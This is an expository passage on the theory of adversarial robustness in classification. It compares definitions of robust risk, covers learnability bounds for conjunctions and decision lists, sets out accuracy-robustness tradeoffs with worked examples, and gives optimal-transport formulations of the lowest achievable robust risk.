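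The same problem can arise in training. A learner given a perturbed point z with h(z) ≠ c(x) will try to change h(z) to c(x), even if h(z) was the true label of z. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) warn in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* that such counterexamples can reduce the classifier's accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

### The case for and against exact in the ball

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the exact-in-the-ball definition because under it an adversary succeeds only when h mislabels the perturbed input z. Under the other two definitions, z may count as an adversarial example even when h(z) is its correct label. If h = c, exact-in-the-ball risk is zero at every radius, so robustness never conflicts with correctness. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also defines adversarial perturbations so that the true labelling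 function has none. Its definition excludes perturbed points outside the input domain too, on the grounds that a classifier need not label them.

This definition requires knowing the true label c(z) of inputs that are not in the sample, so, as Ashtiani and colleagues point out, it cannot be written as a loss ℓ(h, x, y). For example, let h switch at 0.6, let r = 0.05, and take x = 0.48 with label 0. If the true label switches at 0.5, the adversary can reach points from 0.5 to 0.53, which h mislabels, so the loss is 1. If the true label switches at 0.55, h is right on the whole ball and the loss is 0. The classifier, the input and its label are the same in both cases. A test set therefore does not determine the average loss of even a fixed classifier, unless it comes with labels for the perturbed points or an assumption about how far from each input the true label stays constant.

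Even with access to the true labelling function, one cannot always check whether a ball contains an error. A ball of bit strings is finite, so one can ask for the true label of every string in it. Gourdeau and colleagues note that this fails when the coordinates are rational numbers. A search through the ball will eventually find a point where h and c disagree if there is one, but it will never end if there is none. Diochnos and colleagues answer objections of this kind by pointing out that one can define the risk through c(z) and still estimate it through c(x) where the two labels are known to agree.

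Gourdeau and colleagues think the right definition depends on the problem. In their 2022 paper on queries, they suggest the constant-in-the-ball definition when a wide gap separates the classes, and the exact-in-the-ball definition when much of the probability lies near the boundary. Other researchers change the comparison, using a reference classifier or a radius that varies with x.

### How far apart the definitions can be

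Diochnos and colleagues measure the gap on monotone conjunctions, functions that output 1 exactly when every bit in a chosen set is 1. For each definition, they consider both the risk at radius r and the mean number of bit flips an adversary needs. Suppose the input is a uniformly random bit string, the learned conjunction h uses 20 bits, and the true one uses 4.

An adversary usually has to turn every zero among h's 20 bits into a one to change h's prediction. On average 10 of these bits are zeros, so the mean prediction-change distance is 10, plus a negligible 2⁻²⁰ for the strings that h labels 1, where one flip is enough. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, Diochnos and colleagues prove that the mean distance is at most one more than the size of the smaller conjunction, which is 5 here.

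The exact value is easy to find if the 4 bits of the true conjunction are among the 20 bits of h. The two functions then disagree on strings where the 4 bits are all 1 and at least one of the other 16 bits is 0. An adversary can usually reach such a string by flipping only the zeros among the 4 bits, and there are 2 of these on average. The same counting gives the other values in the table.

| Definition | Mean number of flips | Risk at r = 4 |
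|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 10.0 | 0.6% |
| Constant in the ball | 9.5 | 6.6% |
| Exact in the ball | 2.0 | 99.9999% |

The standard risk of h is about 6.25%, which accounts for nearly all of the 6.6%. By the measures in the first two rows, four flips add hardly any risk. The third row differs so much because the adversary changes the true label without changing the prediction of h. Four flips are nearly always enough to make the true label 1, while h still outputs 0.

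A simple learner produces such pairs. It starts with the conjunction of all the bits and deletes those that are 0 in some example with label 1. Diochnos and colleagues ran it 500 times for each of 30 target sizes, on strings of 100 bits, with 7,232 examples per run. When the target had 20 bits or more, examples with label 1 were so rare that the learner almost always saw none and returned the conjunction of all 100 bits. Its standard error was below 0.0001. The mean distance was about 50 for prediction change and for constant in the ball, but about half the size of the target for exact in the ball. A second algorithm, which never uses more than eight bits, gave nearly equal distances under all three definitions for targets of 20 bits or more. The large gap requires a hypothesis much longer than the target.

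### A bound for every classifier on the hypercube

An adversary can turn a small standard risk into a large exact-in-the-ball risk, wherever the errors lie. Diochnos and colleagues again take uniformly random strings of n bits and an adversary who flips bits. For any classifier and any labelling function, if the standard risk is 0.01 and n is large, about 1.17√n flips are enough to raise the exact-in-the-ball risk to 0.5, and about 2.34√n flips raise it to 0.99. For n = 10,000, these are 117 and 234 flips, or 1.2% and 2.3% of the string. Larger constants, 1.52 and 3.04, are valid for every n.

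The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which gives a lower bound on how much a set of a given size grows when all nearby points are added. An adversary that can flip up to r bits succeeds from every string within distance r of the error region. Among error regions with the same number of strings, a Hamming ball, such as the set of all strings with few ones, has the smallest such neighbourhood and so leaves the classifier least vulnerable.

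A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose a classifier errs only on the 1% of strings with the fewest ones, which have at most about 4,884. About half of all strings have at most 5,000 ones, and an adversary can move any of them into this error region by changing at most 116 ones to zeros. For any other error region of the same size, at least as many strings are within 116 bit flips.

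The bound says nothing about a classifier with no errors at all, because its error region is empty. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe a result by Shafahi and others that covers this case for prediction change. Inputs there are points of the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, and the probability density of a class is at most U. If the classifier assigns that class less than half of the volume, an input from the class is misclassified or has a differently labelled point within ℓ2 distance s with probability at least

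1 − U·e^(−πs²)/(2πs).

For U = 1 and s = 1, this is 99.3%, in any number of dimensions.

Images do not satisfy the assumptions behind such bounds. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues scaled high-resolution photographs down to several sizes and found that the part of image space each class occupies shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. The density bound U therefore grows exponentially, and the guaranteed probability falls to zero. Adversarial examples nevertheless became easier to construct at higher resolutions. The experiments do not show whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

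### Learning when the distribution can be anything

If the learner's class contains the true labelling function, the lowest exact-in-the-ball risk in the class is zero. Getting close to zero from random examples is much harder than under standard risk. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this first for dictators, functions that copy a single bit of the input.

Let c₁ copy the first bit and c₂ the second, and suppose the first two bits are equal in every string that occurs. Then c₁ and c₂ give every training example the same label, and a learner has no way to tell which of them is the true function, however many examples it sees. It returns the same h in both cases. Now take any string x that occurs and flip its first bit. At the resulting string z, c₁ and c₂ disagree, so h(z) differs from at least one of them. For every x, the exact-in-the-ball losses of h against c₁ and against c₂ therefore add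 up to at least 1 at radius 1. Averaging over x gives

risk of h against c₁ + risk of h against c₂ ≥ 1.

One of the two risks is at least 1/2. Both c₁ and c₂ have zero standard risk, since they predict every unperturbed string correctly.

The same reasoning rules out almost every other class. Gourdeau and colleagues call a class trivial if it has at most two functions and these differ on every input. Any other class contains two functions that agree on some string and disagree on another. Changing the first string into the second one bit at a time must produce a string z where the functions agree, next to one where they disagree. If all the probability lies on z, the sample again gives no information about which function is the true one, and the sum of the two risks is at least 1. Gourdeau and colleagues use a less extreme distribution that gives every string positive probability but still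 prevents any learner from succeeding with a polynomial number of examples. Hence no nontrivial class is learnable under all distributions, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. Under constant-in-the-ball risk, by contrast, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable when some member has zero risk.

### Smooth distributions and a limit of about log n flips

The proofs above use distributions that put nearly all their weight on a few special strings. Gourdeau and colleagues exclude these by requiring the distribution to be log-Lipschitz, which means that flipping one bit of a string changes its probability by at most a constant factor α. The uniform distribution satisfies this with α = 1. Distributions with independent bits satisfy it with a larger α, as long as no bit is too strongly biased toward 0 or 1.

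For these distributions, the learner that starts with all the bits and deletes the unnecessary ones also works against an adversary who can flip on the order of log n bits. The proof treats short and long targets separately. If the target is short, examples with label 1 are common, so the learner soon finds the target exactly and its exact-in-the-ball risk is zero at every radius. Under the uniform distribution with n = 100, the learner takes 487 examples to have a 95% chance of finding a 5-bit target.

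The learner may never find a long target, but an adversary can rarely reach the resulting errors. The learner never deletes a bit that is in the target, so it can be wrong only at strings where the target is 1. If the target has 40 bits and the adversary can flip seven bits (about log₂ 100), it can reach such a string from only about 0.002% of random strings.

Beyond this order of magnitude, learning fails even under the uniform distribution. Take two conjunctions that share no bits, each of length l, where l grows faster than log n. In a sample of polynomial size, both will probably label every example 0. But about half of all strings have at least l/2 ones among the bits of the second conjunction, and an adversary with l/2 flips can set the rest to 1. The second conjunction then outputs 1, while the first almost always still outputs 0. The adversary can do the same to the first conjunction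 on an independent half of all strings, so the risk of one against the other is about 3/4, and the argument for dictators applies again.

Later work has sharpened the limit and extended it to other classes. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) proves that the number of examples needed for monotone conjunctions grows exponentially with the number of flips. An earlier bound, from *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019), becomes significant for bit strings only at around √n flips, but it holds for a wider range of problems, including half-spaces with normally distributed inputs. The proof uses the fact that a learner with too few examples cannot tell apart two functions that differ on a tiny set, so it is left with a small error region. In high dimensions,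 the neighbourhood of even a small region covers almost everything.

In 2021 Gourdeau and colleagues extended learnability against order log n flips to some decision lists, and the 2022 paper covers all k-decision lists for fixed k. These are chains of if-then rules that each test at most k bits. It remains open whether every algorithm that learns a class from few examples under standard risk also learns it against log n flips under the uniform distribution. The results for every class studied up to 2022 are consistent with a positive answer. Parity functions are learnable against any number of flips under log-Lipschitz distributions, because a learner can identify them exactly from random examples. Under constant-in-the-ball risk, the same functions have risk 1 at a single flip.

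Robust learning can be computationally hard even with enough examples. Gourdeau and colleagues turn any class that is computationally hard to learn into a problem that is easy under standard risk and hard under robust risk. They repeat each input bit 2k + 1 times and append the correct label as the last bit. A standard learner can just read the last bit. An adversary with k flips can corrupt the last bit but cannot change the majority in any block of repeated bits, so a robust learner has to solve the original hard problem. The construction works under both the constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball definitions of error.

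### Letting the learner ask questions

The learner doesn't know the true labels near the sample, so one remedy is to let it ask for them. Gourdeau and colleagues compare two ways of asking in their paper on queries. With a local membership query, the learner chooses a point within a fixed distance of a training example and receives its true label. With a local equivalence query, it proposes a classifier h and learns whether h agrees with c on the whole ball of radius λ around a training example. If not, it receives a point where they disagree.

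Membership queries do not help with conjunctions that may require some bits to be 0 instead of 1. Under the uniform distribution, 2^r examples and 2^(r−1) queries (about a million and half a million when r = 20) can still be too few to learn robustly against r bit flips. A long conjunction outputs 0 on nearly every string, so nearly all the answers are 0 whichever conjunction is true.

Equivalence queries make the same class learnable under every distribution, provided λ = r. The learner starts with a conjunction of 2n conditions, containing both "bit i is 1" and "bit i is 0" for every i, so it outputs 0 on every input. For each example with label 1, it deletes the conditions that the example violates. The remaining conditions include all those of the true conjunction, so every counterexample has true label 1 and removes at least one more condition. Therefore, m examples require at most m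 + 2n queries. For n = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 11,286 examples and at most 11,486 queries.

The guarantee fails if λ is even one less than r. Suppose the distribution puts all its probability on the all-zeros string, and the true function is the conjunction of either the first r bits or the first r + 1 bits. Both functions are 0 everywhere within distance r − 1 of that string, so no query can distinguish them. But they disagree on the string whose first r bits are 1 and whose other bits are 0, which is at distance r.

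*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) separates the two kinds of query on an even simpler class, the functions that output 1 on exactly one string. Equivalence queries make this class learnable under every distribution, but membership queries do not, whatever the query radius. To rule out that the special string lies nearby, a learner with membership queries would have to query every nearby string. A 100-bit string has about 5 × 10²⁰ strings at distance 20 alone.

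On the real line, equivalence queries run into the problem seen at a = 0.501. However close the learner's threshold is to the true one, an adversary with unlimited precision can find a point between them, so the number of counterexamples has no limit. The 2022 paper therefore considers an adversary of precision τ, who may return z only if h and c are each constant, and disagree with each other, on the whole interval of radius τ around z. With τ = 0.01, a threshold within 0.02 of the true one has no valid counterexample. A learner that starts with the range from 0 to 1 and always guesses the middle of what remains therefore receives at most five counterexamples. For half-spaces and inputs that stay within distance B of the origin after perturbation, B²/τ² queries per training example are enough.

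## When the ball crosses a true class boundary

Training a network to withstand perturbations usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel measured this drop by comparing robust models with ordinary networks of the same architecture. On average, the robust models were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, both at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet at 4/255. Of the 184 robust models with at least an approximate match, only two were more accurate than their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

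The definition of robust risk can make some loss unavoidable. It uses the same radius r for every input and requires h to give the whole ball the label of its centre. If two inputs with opposite labels lie within 2r of each other, their balls overlap, and h cannot label both balls correctly.

A classifier can minimize robust risk without losing standard accuracy when the balls of two classes overlap only slightly. Suppose half of all examples lie at 0 with label 0 and half at 1 with label 1. At r = 0.4, a threshold at 0.5 has zero standard risk and zero robust risk. At r = 0.6 the balls overlap, so every classifier has a robust risk of at least 1/2, but a threshold at 0.7 achieves 1/2 and still labels both inputs correctly. At r = 1, each ball contains the other input, so a classifier that is correct on one whole ball mislabels the other input. Every classifier with robust risk 1/2 therefore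 has standard risk 1/2.

### Two distributions with a conflict

In an example by Zhang and colleagues, inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between 0 and 1 in strips of width r. With r = 0.1 there are ten strips, and every ball reaches into a neighbouring strip. The true labelling function has a standard risk of 0 but a robust risk of 1. A classifier that always outputs 0 has a standard risk and a robust risk of 1/2.

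No classifier has a lower robust risk than the constant classifier. We can pair each input in the odd-numbered strips with the input 0.1 to its right. The two inputs have opposite labels and overlapping balls, so any classifier makes a robust error on at least one of them.

The exact-in-the-ball definition, which compares h(z) with the true label of z, reverses the order. The true labelling function has risk 0, and the constant classifier has risk 1 because every ball contains points with true label 1. The order under robust risk also depends on the radius. If the adversary can move inputs by only 0.02, the nine borders between strips each contribute 0.04 to the robust risk of the true labelling function. The total is 0.36, which is lower than the constant classifier's 0.5.

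*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which tiny perturbations are enough. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An adversary who can move each feature by 2η = 0.06 can shift this average by 0.06 towards the wrong label, which reduces the accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the adversary, for any radius below 1.

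Tsipras and colleagues prove that for r ≥ 2η, any classifier with a standard accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 99% standard accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%. The 2η shift gives the weak features of a +1 example exactly the distribution they have in −1 examples. To classify the shifted example correctly, the classifier must output +1 on an input that could also be an ordinary −1 example, where +1 is an error. Only the first feature still differs in distribution, since it is +1 in 95% of the shifted examples and in 5% of ordinary −1 examples. Any input is therefore at most 95/5 = 19 times as likely among shifted examples as among ordinary −1 examples, so the classifier's accuracy on shifted examples is at most 19 times its error rate on ordinary −1 examples.

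This conflict comes from the overlap between the classes. Normal distributions have positive density everywhere, so both labels occur arbitrarily close together, and the most accurate classifier changes its prediction within 0.06 of nearly every input. Whether the *true* label also changes depends on how it is defined. It does if the true label is the more probable one given the features, but not if it is the value of y that generated them, which the adversary cannot change.

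Real images also contain weak features that help accuracy. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that networks classified biomedical images well above chance even when trained only on features that perturbations of up to 4/255 can override. Adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones, and their accuracy fell slightly further when the training radius was 8/255.

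### Ignoring perturbations that change the label

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, blame the apparent conflict on the definition. They introduce a reference classifier g, for instance a human viewer, and call a perturbation v of size at most r adversarial for h only if

h(x) = g(x), g(x+v) = g(x) and h(x+v) ≠ g(x).

Their adversarial risk is the probability that x has such a perturbation. It excludes inputs that h mislabels before any perturbation, which standard risk already counts, and perturbations that change the reference label.

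Suppose the reference g is Bayes optimal, and the learner minimises standard risk plus λ times adversarial risk. Since g has zero adversarial risk and the lowest possible standard risk, it minimises the sum for every λ ≥ 0, and any other minimiser must be equally accurate. The conflict therefore disappears in both examples above. It can return if g is not Bayes optimal, because a large λ then pushes the learner towards g's mistakes.

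The new definition handles the striped example better than the weak-features example. There, it gives the Bayes classifier a perfect score, although an adversary can still make that classifier output the wrong label for more than 99% of inputs. Those are real failures if y is something that editing the input cannot change, such as whether a tumour is malignant. The definition also does not penalise a classifier for keeping its answer when the true label changes. In the striped example, the constant classifier has zero adversarial risk and ranks lower only because of its standard risk.

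Suggala and colleagues also prove that ordinary robust risk causes no conflict if the margin region of some Bayes classifier has probability zero. This condition allows opposite labels at the same point. In their test, inputs are uniform on two squares whose nearest sides are 2 apart, and the label is +1 with probability 0.3 on the left square and 0.7 on the right. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 examples, and the standard risk stayed at its minimum of 0.3 for ℓ∞ radii up to 1, half the gap, but could rise for larger radii. The conflict therefore depends on how close together the regions with different *majority* labels are, and noisy labels alone do not cause it.

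Liu (2026) makes a similar distinction, calling a perturbation relevant if it changes the true class and irrelevant otherwise. Relevance is separate from size, so a small perturbation can be relevant and a large one irrelevant.

### How far apart the classes are

The examples above do not apply to real data whose classes are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). The table gives the smallest distances for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. For the last two, the training-set distances leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

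| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

In the image datasets that Yang and colleagues measured, every distance between classes is more than twice the usual perturbation radius. They prove that if all inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has robust risk zero at radius r. This classifier assigns each point to the class with the nearest possible input. It works because a perturbed point is within r of its own class and, by the triangle inequality, at least r from every other. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in image classification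 and results from training methods.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the underlying distribution. This is a serious limitation in high dimensions. If we draw 50,000 examples from the distribution with 10,000 weak features, any two with opposite labels will almost certainly be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞, because at least one feature will differ by that much. This distance is over 30 times 2r = 0.12, yet no classifier can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust on that distribution. A wide gap between the images in a dataset therefore doesn't rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

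The gap also doesn't show how far an image is from losing its label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack at radius 8/255 on their best CIFAR-10 network, which mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the perturbed versions of these images. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one human gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the humans made the same mistake as the network, and the other invalid images showed no clear object.

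Some CIFAR-10 images stop showing their original class at a distance of 0.031, although training images with different labels are at least 0.212 apart. The dataset does not include the images in between. The figure of 727 is rough because there were only four raters.

### A radius for each input

Classes may be close together in one part of the input space and far apart in another. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, use four equally likely points in the plane. The points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) have label 0, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) have label 1. The left pair is only 0.2 apart, so no classifier has zero robust risk at a radius above 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 has zero robust risk up to that radius, but it passes unnecessarily close to (1, 0.9). A boundary that rose to 1.45 on the right would leave 0.55 on each side there, but its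 robust risk at r = 0.1 would be no lower.

How large a single radius can safely be depends on the margin region of the Bayes classifier. Chowdhury and Urner call its probability, as a function of r, the margin rate Φ(r). For the classifier with the lowest robust risk,

standard risk ≤ robust risk ≤ robust risk of the Bayes classifier ≤ Bayes risk + Φ(r).

If 1% of inputs lie in the Bayes classifier's margin region, the most robust classifier is at most one percentage point less accurate than the best possible. Chowdhury and Urner also prove that with a slightly larger radius, the most robust and most accurate classifiers can disagree on half of the data, even when the classes are separated. For example, with the two inputs at 0 and 1 and r = 0.6, the constant classifier has the same robust risk as the threshold at 0.7, so a learner that minimises only robust risk may return either.

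An alternative, the adaptive robust loss, is 1 if h mislabels x or changes its answer inside the largest ball around x on which the Bayes classifier is constant. Since the Bayes classifier is unknown, the radius is estimated from the sample as c times the distance from x to the nearest example with a different label. For c ≤ 1/2, balls around examples with different labels never overlap.

In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) replace the ball with a region V_x, which contains every point that is closer to x than to any input whose majority label differs from that of x. Suppose again that one class lies between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. For x = 1, the region extends to 1.5 on the right. For x = 0.2, it extends to 1.1 on the right and without limit on the left. A single radius for all inputs could not exceed 0.5 without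 causing robust errors. In the striped example, V_x reaches halfway from x to the borders of its strip, so the true labelling function has zero robust risk over these regions.

The ideal classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever data occur and elsewhere gives each point the label of the nearest point where they do. Its robust accuracy over the regions V_x equals the Bayes accuracy, and no equally accurate classifier is robust over strictly larger regions around every input. Nearest-neighbour voting approaches this classifier as the sample size n grows, provided the number of voters k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n. For ordinary accuracy, k only has to grow without limit and more slowly than n. Robustness needs more voters because the vote has to be right throughout V_x, not only at x.

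Varying the radius removes the conflict in theory, but in practice someone has to estimate how far each label extends. For images, the distance to the nearest differently labelled example is a poor estimate of this. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest such distance is 0.106, more than three times the radius at which Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 invalid images.

### Classifiers that keep their answer too long

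When the radius is too large, low robust risk can be a fault. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study perturbations within the ball that change the label people give but not the classifier's prediction. These are errors under the exact-in-the-ball definition, but ordinary robust risk treats them as successes.

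To construct such examples for MNIST, the researchers took a test digit and searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then changed the original towards that image as far as the radius allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

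| Perturbation | Images with a new human label |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| About 26 pixels changed by any amount, automatic | 55% |

One network is proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of the test images under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at this radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the human raters' only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the label of the original digit, and people often see a different digit after the change.

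Among the automatically generated examples at radius 0.3 that human raters gave a new label, an undefended network agreed with the raters on 33%, and one adversarially trained at that radius agreed on none. Training with larger radii reduced agreement. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, but networks trained this way against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

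Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because the altered digits do not resemble anything in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which the sign of one feature, always ±0.5, determines the true label. A second feature, always ±1, has the same sign in nearly all the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second feature is almost always right and keeps its prediction under perturbations of up to 0.99, although any perturbation above 0.5 can change the true label. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels resembles the second feature because it helps to recognise an 8 but does not make a digit an 8.

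Choosing a better norm would not easily prevent the ball from crossing a true class boundary. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if, under some distance, inputs of the same class were always closer to each other than to inputs of other classes, copying the label of the nearest example would classify perfectly. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as the classification task.

Smaller radii do not guarantee agreement with people either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) finds that ImageNet networks trained to be robust at 4/255 can still categorise images very differently from humans. The networks differed in architecture, data and training method, so the comparison cannot show what causes the mismatch.

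### Definition, data and model class

In the striped example, the whole conflict comes from the definition. For the CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked, the definition accounts for only part of the robust risk, since 7.27 of the 26.29 percentage points come from images that the raters judged invalid. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. The human estimate assumes that people would recognise every image the network got right. On images that kept their label, the network is still about 17 points below people.

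Much of that remainder looks like a failure to generalise from limited data. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 99.84% of training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images. Under attack, these figures fell to about 93% and 43.51%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gaps. Combined with the TRADES method, it raised test accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32% and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a theoretical counterpart, a family of distributions for which an accurate classifier is easy to learn from data but a robust one is not, even though a perfectly robust one always exists.

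A restricted model class can add to the conflict between standard and adversarial risk even with unlimited data. Suggala and colleagues consider two normally distributed classes that differ slightly in each of d features, and linear classifiers that may use only the first half of the features. The most accurate such classifier has a standard risk of 15.9%, compared with 7.9% for the best classifier on all the features. Its adversarial risk exceeds 95% at an ℓ∞ radius proportional to 1/√d, because an adversary can alter the first half of the features and offset the change in the second half, which leaves the reference classifier's label unchanged.

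Data and scale appear to have a large effect on ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network was about 10 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, which reached 93.81%. Bartoldson and colleagues' much larger network, trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, reaches 93.68%, about two points below the 96% that Bunzel lists for ordinary networks of a similar design. Nobody has determined how much of those two points comes from weak features like those Tsipras and colleagues describe, which a robust classifier has to give up however much data it has.

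## Robust risk as an expanded set, and the best achievable value

Nobody knows how much of a robust network's remaining error on real images is unavoidable. But for two classes with known distributions, a formula gives the lowest robust risk that any classifier can reach. The formula comes from describing robust risk in terms of regions of the input space instead of individual examples.

### Expanding the two regions

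Let A be the region where h outputs 1 and B the region where it outputs 0. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of inputs with label 0 and label 1, and suppose the two labels are equally common. An input with label 0 has robust loss 1 exactly when its ball contains a point of A, which means that it lies within distance r of a point of A. We write A^r for the set of all such inputs. It is A expanded by r, the union of the balls of radius r around all the points of A. The same holds for label 1 and B, so

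R_r(h) = ½·P₀(A^r) + ½·P₁(B^r).

In the example on the line, where h switches at 0.6 and r = 0.05, A^r starts at 0.55. All inputs with label 0 lie below 0.5, so the first term is zero. B^r ends at 0.65, and the inputs with label 1 are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, so 30% of them lie in B^r. The robust risk is half of this, 0.15, as before. The overlap of the two expanded sets is the margin region, from 0.55 to 0.65.

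### Sets without a probability

The formula requires the expanded sets to have probabilities. A distribution assigns probabilities to the Borel sets, which one can build from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A^r is a union of one ball for each point of A, usually uncountably many. The union always has a probability if the balls are open (without their surface), because it is then an open set, but it may not be a Borel set if the balls are closed (with their surface). Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that for every r > 0 there is a Borel set whose expansion by closed balls is not Borel.

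They also prove that this causes few problems. Every distribution extends uniquely to the universally measurable sets, which include the expansion of every Borel set. In ordinary n-dimensional space, the robust risk is well defined for any Lebesgue measurable region A. The proof uses the fact that the expansion of A lies between the set of points at distance less than r from A and the set of points at distance at most r. These two sets differ only in the points at distance exactly r. Near each such point, slightly closer to A, there is a small ball that contains none of them, and a set with such gaps at every small scale has volume zero.

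If both classes have probability densities, open and closed balls therefore give the same robust risk. They can give different values when single points have positive probability. Suppose every input with label 0 lies at 0, every input with label 1 lies at 2, and h outputs 1 exactly when the input is at least 0.5. At r = 0.5, the closed ball around 0 contains the point 0.5, so the robust risk is ½. The open ball does not contain that point, so the robust risk is 0.

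Robust risk can be undefined when the perturbation sets are not balls. Ashtiani and colleagues take x uniform between 0 and 2 and a threshold classifier that switches at 1. They choose a non-measurable set M of numbers between 0 and 1. For x in M, and for x = 1, the perturbation set is the whole interval from 0 to 2. For every other x, it is a small open interval around x that stays on the same side of 1. Each perturbation set is an open interval containing x, but the margin region consists of M and the point 1. If the classifier's labels are all correct, its robust risk would have to be the probability of M, which does not exist. The construction lacks the symmetry that balls have, since an adversary can move any x in M to 1.5 but cannot move 1.5 back to x.

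Measurability is not a problem for a network that thresholds a continuous score, because its region A is closed, its region B is open, and the expansions of both are measurable. It matters when searching for the best possible classifier, because the search covers every region, however irregular.

### Moving the whole distribution

The formula can also be read as letting the adversary change the distributions, with the classifier's error rate then computed in the usual way. The adversary may replace P₀ and P₁ with any distributions Q₀ and Q₁, respectively, that it can produce by moving each input at most r. In optimal transport terms, each Qᵢ is within ∞-Wasserstein distance r of Pᵢ. The standard risk of h on the moved data is ½·Q₀(A) + ½·Q₁(B), and its largest value over all permitted Q₀ and Q₁ is the robust risk.

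Q₀(A) is at most P₀(A^r) because any input the adversary moves into A must start within distance r of A. To reach this bound, the adversary moves every input of A^r to a nearby point of A and leaves the others alone. In the example on the line, it moves the inputs between 0.6 and 0.65 down by 0.05, after which h has a standard risk of 0.15.

The conditions are needed because the adversary's rule for choosing destinations must be measurable. Pydi and Jog prove that the two readings agree for every Borel region A, and in n-dimensional space for every region that has a volume. For Borel regions, a fixed rule that sends each input to a single destination attains the maximum, so the adversary gains nothing from randomness. A fixed rule is also enough for losses other than the 0-1 loss if they are upper semicontinuous, which means that the loss at a point is never below the limit of its values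 nearby.

The limit r must hold for every input, not just on average. Suppose the two labels are equally likely, inputs with label 0 are uniform between 0 and 1, and all inputs with label 1 lie at 0. If each input can move by at most 0.25, a classifier that outputs 1 up to 0.25 and 0 above it has a robust risk of 0.25, because the adversary can cause errors only on label-0 inputs up to 0.5. If 0.25 limits only the average movement within each class, the adversary can halve every label-0 input and spread the label-1 inputs evenly from 0 to 0.5. Both classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier has a risk of 0.5.

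### The lowest possible robust risk

In 2019 the same researchers had already proved a formula for the lowest robust risk over all classifiers, for equally common labels. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give it as

lowest robust risk = ½·(1 − D),

and mention that Bhagoji and others had obtained a similar result. To define D, match all the probability of one class with all the probability of the other, splitting the probability at a point among several partners if necessary. Some of the partners will be more than 2r apart. D is the smallest share of such distant pairs that any matching can achieve.

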